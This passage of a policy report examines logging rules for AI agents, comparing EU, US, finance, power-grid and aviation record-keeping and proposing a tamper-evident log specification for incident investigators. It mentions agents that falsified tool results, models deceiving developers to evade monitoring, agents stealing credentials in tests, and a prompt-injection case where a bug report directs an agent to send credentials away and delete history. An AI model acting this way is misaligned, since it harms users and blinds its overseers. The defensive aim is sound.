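The standard also depends on other documents. Providers choose which events to log through risk management, and the European standard on that subject, prEN 18228, is itself still a draft. The reference to ISO/IEC 24970 has no date, and under the draft's rules an undated reference means the latest edition, including amendments. Unless CEN adds a date before publication, a revision of the international standard could change what the European one requires while its own text stays the same. That resembles the problem with OpenTelemetry's "latest" setting, and the remedy is the same: a provider should record which edition it followed. (Page headers in the draft also give its number as prEN 18226-1, so anyone citing it from a loose page would name the wrong document.)

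### Reporting duties for the largest models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. The European Commission (2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, from its draft guidance on Article 73. Providers of these models report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55, which requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

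Providers can show compliance with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which sets time limits that define "undue delay". Two American states have their own reporting laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | First report due |
|---|---|
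| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

These deadlines presuppose that a developer can quickly find out what its models did. Anthropic's late discovery of the January incident suggests how difficult that is. An early report is still useful because it lets authorities request the logs before they expire, but it may need correction.

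SB 53 requires a report to give only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The code of practice expects more detail, including the chain of events, the model involved and, eventually, a root cause analysis. Developers can give their best approximations of the start and end dates if the exact dates are unclear. Those that follow the code send the AI Office updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

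The record-keeping terms cover reports and policies more than logs. Under the code, developers keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. This is a strong rule for material an investigator has already found, but it doesn't preserve ordinary transcripts from before anyone suspected a problem. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions, also for five years, but it doesn't require them to log what their models do.

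Whether a developer has to report an incident at all can also depend on the quality of its logs. Under SB 53, incidents that must be reported include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to notice the deception first, and one that keeps few records, or makes little effort to read them, might honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

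### Agent identity and audit

These laws barely address which agent performed an action, or on whose authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on that question. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which proposes a project to show how companies could use existing identity standards, such as OAuth, for agents. The paper raises questions about whether an agent's identity should stay the same or change with each task, how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and how to log its actions and intentions so that others can verify the record.

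The paper's questions closely match the attribution problems in real incidents, but they are not requirements. Intentions will also be harder to log than actions, because the obvious source for an agent's intention is the model's own reasoning, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation that relied on it.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It finds that some principles already have compatible tools that would make shared standards easier, while systems of many agents remain a research problem. It also notes that responsibility is spread among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. A logging rule that binds only one of these groups would therefore miss part of the evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, binds the provider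 of a high-risk system, but the cloud provider's audit log may be the only record of which account an agent used.

### How specific the instruments are

The table grades each instrument on five things an investigator needs. The grades for the two standards are based on the free previews and VDE's summary.

| Instrument | Clock tolerance | Schema version | Source identity | Completeness test | Tamper evidence |
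|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 | No | No | Only people who verify biometric matches | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Provider sets and justifies its own | Structures documented, but no version in each record | Component; user where privacy permits | No; failure handling documented | Provider identifies its needs; no method set |
| prEN 18229-1, 2026 draft | None in preview | None in preview | Implied by the definition of traceability | None in preview, though integrity includes completeness | Has a clause on log protection, outside the preview |
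| EU code of practice | No; approximate dates allowed | No | Model involved | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| NIST concept paper | No | No | Topic for study | No | Topic for study |

A "no" is not always a defect, since the state laws deal with reporting and nobody would expect them to specify a clock. The important gap is in the two standards, which should turn the EU AI Act's general wording into requirements that an engineer can implement and an auditor can test. The standards' full texts may contain more, especially on storage and protection.

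There are reasonable arguments for keeping the wording general. The same law has to cover a hiring tool that runs once a week and a medical device that reacts within milliseconds. A one-second timing tolerance would be needlessly strict for the hiring tool and too loose to be useful for the device. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 adds that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is in use, that the answer may change afterwards, and that logging costs money and makes systems slower and larger. More detailed logs also hold more personal data, which somebody could steal or misuse. A law that listed field names would become outdated, as OpenTelemetry's repeated changes show.

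The argument against general wording is that it sets no threshold, so no provider can fail to comply. A provider that decides what is "appropriate" can choose a standard its existing logs already meet, and it may have an interest in keeping those logs vague. General wording also lets every provider use a different structure, so an authority comparing incidents at five companies may have to decode five kinds of log, much as the Danish police had to with phone records.

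The arguments for flexibility are much stronger for some parts of a log than for others. Privacy is a good reason to limit the text of conversations, but schema versions, measured clock offsets and counts of records sent contain almost no personal data. Cost is a good reason not to keep every input for ten years, but not to leave out tamper evidence, which added little overhead in tests. The variety of systems is a reason to let tolerances differ, but a law could still require every provider to state one.

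ISO/IEC 24970 already takes this approach to timestamp accuracy. Extending it to the other columns of the table would require providers to declare how they identify a schema version, what share of events they expect to capture and how a reader could detect a change. Auditors could then test each declaration against the system. They would also need the power to reject weak declarations, because a provider could otherwise declare that its clocks were accurate to within an hour and still comply. Financial regulators avoid this problem by setting the tolerance themselves, but the systems they oversee are far more alike than AI systems, which include both hiring tools and medical devices.

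## Writing a logging specification an investigator can use

Regulators in finance, power and aviation have regulated recorders closely for years, mostly because investigators struggled to reconstruct market crashes, blackouts and accidents from the records they had. The regulations show which parts of a logging specification need a numerical requirement and which need a document.

### Finance: clocks, versions and error rates

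Trading computers can send thousands of orders a second, so a regulator looking for manipulation may need to know which of two nearly simultaneous orders came first. EU and US rules therefore limit how much a firm's clock may differ from reference time.

| Whose clock | EU limit | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and other trading venues | 100 microseconds if the system responds within 1 millisecond, otherwise 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
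| Firms trading by computer | 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading | 50 milliseconds |
| Trades that people arrange or enter by hand | 1 second | 1 second |

The EU limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes* (2025) to a regulation that replaced one from 2017. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, gives the regulation's number as 2025/1155 and the start date for its clock rules as 2 March 2026. The EU updated the rules because it is creating consolidated tapes, which combine trading data from many venues and need synchronised timestamps.

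The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) explains why the limits differ. Accurate clocks cost money, and a better clock wouldn't make the record of a trade agreed by phone much more accurate, because some time passes before anyone enters it. The regulation also requires venues and their members to identify the exact point where their systems apply the timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement every year. A rule like this would have helped in the Read case, where the experts disagreed about which event a timestamp marked.

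In the United States, exchanges and brokers report orders and trades to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* describes the trading data then as inconsistent across the exchanges and associations that held it. The problem had become obvious after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account of less than an hour of trading. Brokers' clocks could be a full second off until 2016, when the SEC approved a 50-millisecond limit for computer clocks, according to *Regulatory Notice 16-23* (2016) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

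Firms also have to report their own clock errors. FINRA CAT (2020), the company that runs the audit trail, requires a report if a broker's computer clock is off by 100 milliseconds even once, or exceeds its 50-millisecond limit ten times in 24 hours. A firm would not have to report a clock that was 80 milliseconds off nine times in that period. The report is due by 8 a.m. on the third trading day afterwards and lists each time the error passed the threshold, so that regulators know which records to treat with caution.

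CAT handles format changes far more carefully than most agent software. When the SEC dropped a reporting requirement for certain price requests, FINRA CAT published version 4.2.0 of its specification on 30 April 2026, in both a clean copy and one with the changes marked. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) schedules the new format for testing on 23 November and for use on 14 December, so firms had more than seven months' notice. Customers' names, addresses and years of birth are also being removed, in two steps. The system has ignored these fields since July, and from 7 December it is due to reject any file that contains them.

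FINRA CAT also publishes error rates, which fell from 0.4606% for shares and 0.1420% for options in March 2026 to 0.0904% and 0.0528% in July. Each rate is errors divided by records processed, so it leaves out any record that a firm never sent. CAT can find some of these missing records by comparing one firm's record of sending an order with another's record of receiving it. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) has separate columns for mismatches between firms, late records and rejected records, and gives the rate before and after corrections for most types of error.

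In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep the 50-millisecond limit for most clocks, and would require firms to check them before the market opens and keep the results for at least three years. Comments are open until 25 January 2027.

### Power: the 2003 blackout

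On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Most of the collapse took only a few minutes, and the records came from many companies' power stations, substations and control rooms. The joint US–Canadian task force said in its 2004 final report that much of the data was timestamped, but companies had done this in different ways and not all the clocks followed the national standard. Its investigators had to check thousands of items to establish the sequence of events, and concluded that synchronised recorders would have made the work much faster.

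Investigators can use the grid to align such records. A failing power line changes the voltage over a wide area almost at once, so they can match the change on a recorder with a bad clock to the same change on one with a good clock. This time anchor works only for events large enough for both recorders to detect. AI agents on separate machines seldom share such a signal.

The blackout also involved a silent failure of the kind that schema drift can cause. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour. They received no alarms as their lines failed, and had no heartbeat check to warn them that the alarm software had stopped.

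The task force recommended making synchronised recorders compulsory. The current standard is PRC-002, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding rules for the grid. It requires the clocks on the recorders it covers to be within 2 milliseconds of UTC, about an eighth of one cycle of the grid's alternating current. Owners must keep the data retrievable for ten days and supply it in standard file formats within 30 days of a request. If a recorder fails, they have 90 days to restore it or submit a plan for doing so.

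Keeping logs for ten days is enough to investigate a blackout, because everybody notices one right away, but it would be useless for an AI incident like the one Anthropic discovered seven months after it happened.

### Aviation: the document behind the recorder

A flight data recorder stores a stream of binary numbers. A separate document for the aircraft gives the position of each measurement in the stream and the formula that converts it into degrees, feet or knots. Airlines modify aircraft and replace sensors, so two planes of the same model can need different documents.

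If the document is missing, investigators can try the manufacturer's standard layout or one from a similar aircraft, then check the results against known facts. Before take-off, for example, the recorded altitude should match the airport's. This works for common measurements but may not reveal the meaning of an obscure switch.

An outdated document is more dangerous because it can produce wrong values that look plausible. Suppose a recorder stores 300 for the position of a control surface, and the document gives 0.1 degrees per unit. The investigator would calculate 30 degrees. If the airline had since fitted a sensor that measures 0.05 degrees per unit, the true position was 15 degrees, and the investigator might wrongly blame the pilot for an extreme movement.

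The EU's Regulation 965/2012 therefore requires commercial airlines to keep the conversion document up to date. Airlines must also preserve the recordings for 60 days after an accident unless the investigating authority directs otherwise. They must regularly check that the recorders still work. Official guidance recommends inspecting a recording about once a year, with longer intervals for some equipment. An inspection can expose a wrong formula while the people who changed the sensor still remember the change.

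### General standards for log formats

General standards already cover some of what agent logs need. RFC 3339, an internet standard from 2002, specifies how to write a timestamp, as in 2026-11-12T09:13:52.250Z. It requires a four-digit year, seconds, and either "Z" for UTC or an offset from it, so timestamps stay unambiguous when the clocks go back. The format has no field for the size of the clock's error.

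RFC 5424, from 2009, defines the modern version of syslog, a widely used format for sending log messages. The older format left out the year and the time zone. An RFC 5424 message can look like this, though a program would write it on one line:

```
<134>1 2026-11-12T09:13:52.250Z host-12 office-agent 4711 TOOL
[timeQuality tzKnown="1" isSynced="1" syncAccuracy="16000"]
[origin software="office-agent" swVersion="3.2.0"]
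[meta sequenceId="38"] Bash finished
```

The syncAccuracy value means the clock may be off by up to 16,000 microseconds (16 milliseconds). The message also has a sequence number and the program's version, so a standard from 2009 covers three things investigators most often lack. But all of these elements are optional, and the sequence number starts over whenever the logging program restarts. The "1" before the timestamp is the version of the syslog format, so it doesn't help an investigator interpret the agent's own fields.

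NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006) lists inconsistent formats and timestamps among the main difficulties in managing logs, and recommends clear responsibilities and regular checks. Its example retention periods range from one or two weeks for low-impact systems to between three and twelve months for high-impact ones. NIST's 2023 draft revision concentrates on planning. These are recommendations, and they predate agents that can rewrite their own logs.

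### What developers should keep about agents

The most detailed list for agents comes from Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They started with the possible causes of an incident, identified the information needed to test each one, and sorted that information into three groups.

- **Activity logs:** complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, session, model and component.
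- **System records:** documentation, and a change log for each model version that covers training data, training methods and the scaffold. Investigators may also need access to the same model in the same environment, to rerun the incident.
- **Tool records:** what the agent asked each tool to do, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

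They suggest keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. Their example is Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. They also recommend longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those with access to a user's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong.

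The list appeared in 2025, so the July 2026 inquiry is a fair test of it.

| Problem in the inquiry | What the list would have provided |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Timestamps, but no rule that each action needs one or that its error be stated |
| OpenAI's repair erased the agents' earlier messages | The server's state, if somebody had thought of a package server as a tool |
| Agents falsified tool results | A record of the results, including the false ones |
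| Container resets removed activity | A duty to keep complete records, but no way to notice a gap |
| The first set of transcripts held a minority of the activity | The missing transcripts on request, but no index to show that they existed |
| Investigators could not question the main model | Access to the model |

The last problem limited what could be learned about causes. OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented experiments like those that later led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation. Had OpenAI followed the list, it would have arranged secure access for investigators.

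Ezell and colleagues' list is therefore a good guide to what to keep, but it is less useful for checking whether the records are accurate, complete and honest. Most of the trouble in July came from records that fell short in these ways.

### The specification

The specification below adds those checks. It is meant for agents that can run commands or use the internet. The costs are rough estimates, and the byte counts are per action.

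| Requirement | Error it prevents | Test that shows it is met | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end time of every action in UTC, with the clock's maximum error, which must stay below 50 milliseconds | Wrong order; estimated times | 300 random actions agree with a second machine's times, within the stated errors | 100 bytes |
| Schema version in every record; definitions, parser and sample records archived | Misread fields | The archived parser decodes a year-old sample correctly | 20 bytes; a few hours' work per format change |
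| Exact model version, and a hash of the prompt, settings and scaffold | Blaming the wrong model or missing a change | Changing one setting changes the hash | 150 bytes; an archive of configurations |
| Identifiers for the run, agent, parent agent, credential and person responsible | Blaming the wrong agent or person | A tester starts three sub-agents, and a colleague attributes every action from the log | 200 bytes |
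| Sequence numbers, a restore number, heartbeats and a closing total | Unnoticed gaps | A tester deletes ten records and resets a container, and the checking program reports both | 50 bytes |
| A second record of tool calls and results on a machine the agent can't write to | Falsified results | A tester fakes a result inside the container, and the comparison finds it | Up to double the storage |
| An index of all runs, built by the system that assigns computers to them | Selective exports | The developer produces 300 runs that an auditor picks at random | Under 1 kilobyte per run |
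| Text kept for 12 months and other fields for three years, with a hold that stops deletion | Expired evidence | A test record under a hold survives its deletion date | Storage |
| A yearly rehearsal | Faults that nobody predicted | Outsiders reconstruct a staged incident in five days | About four weeks of staff time |

If a check of 300 random items finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The index needs a further check, because a run could be missing from it too. Comparing the index's total with the provider's bill for computing time would reveal large omissions.

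US brokers already meet the 50-millisecond limit. Two clocks that meet it can disagree by at most 100 milliseconds. A model usually takes longer than that to read a tool's result and request the next action, so a cause would rarely have a later timestamp than its effect. A limit of 100 microseconds would cost more and add little because these steps are slow. The EU relaxes its rule for trades made by phone for the same reason.

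A 12-month retention period is twice the EU AI Act's minimum and would have covered Anthropic's January incident. Fields without text take up little space and contain less personal data, so developers can keep them longer. A hold on deletion also has to cover repairs, such as the one that erased the July agents' early messages.

The machine that holds the second record needs different administrator passwords from the first machine, and it should regularly deposit its latest hash with an outside party. An agent that took over both machines could still falsify new records on each.

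The rehearsal is the easiest item to drop and probably the most useful. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, so few people have tried to use logs like these. A good exercise would plant several faults, such as a clock ten seconds slow, a falsified result and a missing hour of records, without telling the team what to look for. Nobody who built the logging system should be on the team, because they could fill gaps in the logs from memory.

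### One complete record

This is how the specification would record the invented tool call from the first section, in which the agent's clock was about 15 seconds fast and the command text was missing.

```
schema            agent-action/2.1.0
run_id            run-0047
agent_id          office-agent-1
parent_agent_id   none
task_owner        person-5521
credential_id     key-04
machine           host-12
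restore_number    0
sequence          38
event             tool_call_finished
tool_call_id      call-0193
attempt           1
requested_by      message-0192
start_time        2026-11-12T09:13:51.838Z
end_time          2026-11-12T09:13:52.250Z
max_clock_error   16 ms
received_time     2026-11-12T09:14:09.900Z
model             example-model-2026-10-02
scaffold          office-agent 3.2.0
configuration     sha256 6f1a...
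tool              Bash 5.2
input             sha256 c40d..., 214 bytes, complete
output            sha256 9b77..., 31 bytes, complete
exit_status       0
second_record     gateway-7, entry 88213
previous_hash     sha256 15d8...
```

The program calculates the maximum clock error from its last synchronisation. Suppose that it corrected its clock 60 seconds ago, that the exchange with the time server took 24 milliseconds, that the clock drifts by no more than 50 parts per million, and that the server is accurate to 1 millisecond:

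```
maximum error = delay / 2  +  drift limit × time since correction  +  server error
              = 24 ms / 2  +  0.00005 × 60,000 ms                  +  1 ms
              = 12 + 3 + 1 = 16 ms
```

With a synchronised clock, the gap between the event and its receipt is 17.65 seconds instead of 2.65, and nearly all of it is delay. The outside server, which logged times in whole seconds, recorded the file's arrival at 09:13:52. If its clock was right and the command waited for the upload, the file arrived between 09:13:52.000 and 09:13:52.266.

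The command text and its output are in a separate store, under the hashes shown. A reader can detect truncation from the lengths and the word "complete". "None" in the parent field means the agent had no parent. The program would write "unknown" if it could not determine the parent. The exit status replaces the ambiguous "success = true" because the schema can define zero to mean only that the command ended without reporting an error.

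The requested_by field identifies the model's message that asked for the tool call, and through it everything the model had read by then. *Clawed and Dangerous* describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent follows them using permissions it legitimately has, and the log shows only a series of ordinary tool calls. With requested_by, an investigator could trace the credential upload to the model's message, and from there to the hidden instructions.

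### What the storage costs

Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs, each with 500 tool calls and a million tokens of text. A million tokens of English takes up about 4 megabytes, and each action record about 1 kilobyte.

| Item | Per run | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Action records | 0.5 MB | 50 GB |
| Text of the transcript | 4 MB | 400 GB |
| Second copy of both | 4.5 MB | 450 GB |
| Total | 9 MB | 900 GB |

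At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of this for a year would cost $270, before any compression.

The figure depends on storing each message only once. A model typically receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a program that saves the complete input each time would save the first message 500 times. With an average input of about 2 megabytes, each run would take 1 gigabyte instead of 4 megabytes. The 100,000 runs would need 100 terabytes and cost $30,000 a year, even without a second copy. Recording a list of message identifiers for each input, instead of the full text, preserves the same information.

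Images can also raise the cost. If a web-browsing agent took a 200-kilobyte screenshot at each of its 500 steps, the screenshots would add 100 megabytes per run, or 10 terabytes in all. Storing one copy would cost $3,000 a year.

### Privacy, trade secrets and volume

Privacy is the most serious objection. Transcripts contain what customers typed and what agents read about other people, and a year's worth would attract thieves. Storing the text separately from the other fields helps, because an investigator can establish the order of events and look for gaps without reading anyone's messages. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which records US securities trading, has moved in this direction by removing names, addresses and birth years while keeping identifiers that let regulators follow a customer's trades. Developers could also delete customers' text after 30 days unless somebody places a hold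 on it, and log every access to it.

With this protection, if a customer's incident comes to light after two months, the remaining fields may show what the agent did but not why. That is a reasonable trade-off for many services. It is harder to justify for a developer's own tests, which involve no customers. Both the July attack and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests. Test transcripts can still contain other people's data, such as the credentials that agents found or stole, so access to them needs limits.

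Trade secrets limited what could be published from the July inquiry. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators worked from unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises. The public report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

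That arrangement answers most of the objection, since a company can let investigators read its logs without publishing them. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of what was missing. A regulator with its own right to see the logs would depend less on the company's consent. The hash of the configuration also helps, because it reveals nothing by itself, but if the company later shows an investigator the settings, the investigator can use the hash to confirm that the agent ran with them.

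The objection about volume is weak if it refers to storage. Even if each of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched were 4 megabytes, storing one copy of the text would cost about $48,000 a month, which is little for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. METR spent about $300 of computing credits per transcript in its analysis, though the transcripts were very long and METR searched them many times. At a hundredth of that price, reading the 100,000 runs in the example would cost about $300,000, more than 1,000 times the cost of storage. Developers will therefore read most logs only when something prompts them to, and the index and identifiers matter because they let an investigator find the few hundred that are relevant.

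Who pays for logs can also be disputed. The SEC (2026) published a proposed fee of $1 per million shares traded to fund the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for the rest of 2026. Although the fee sounds small, Nasdaq, Citadel and several industry groups supported moving the cost to public funds when the SEC asked for comments in April, and the November proposal would do so. CAT serves regulators more than the firms that fund it. Similarly, agent logs that a developer keeps mainly for outside investigators would serve those investigators more than the developer who pays for them.
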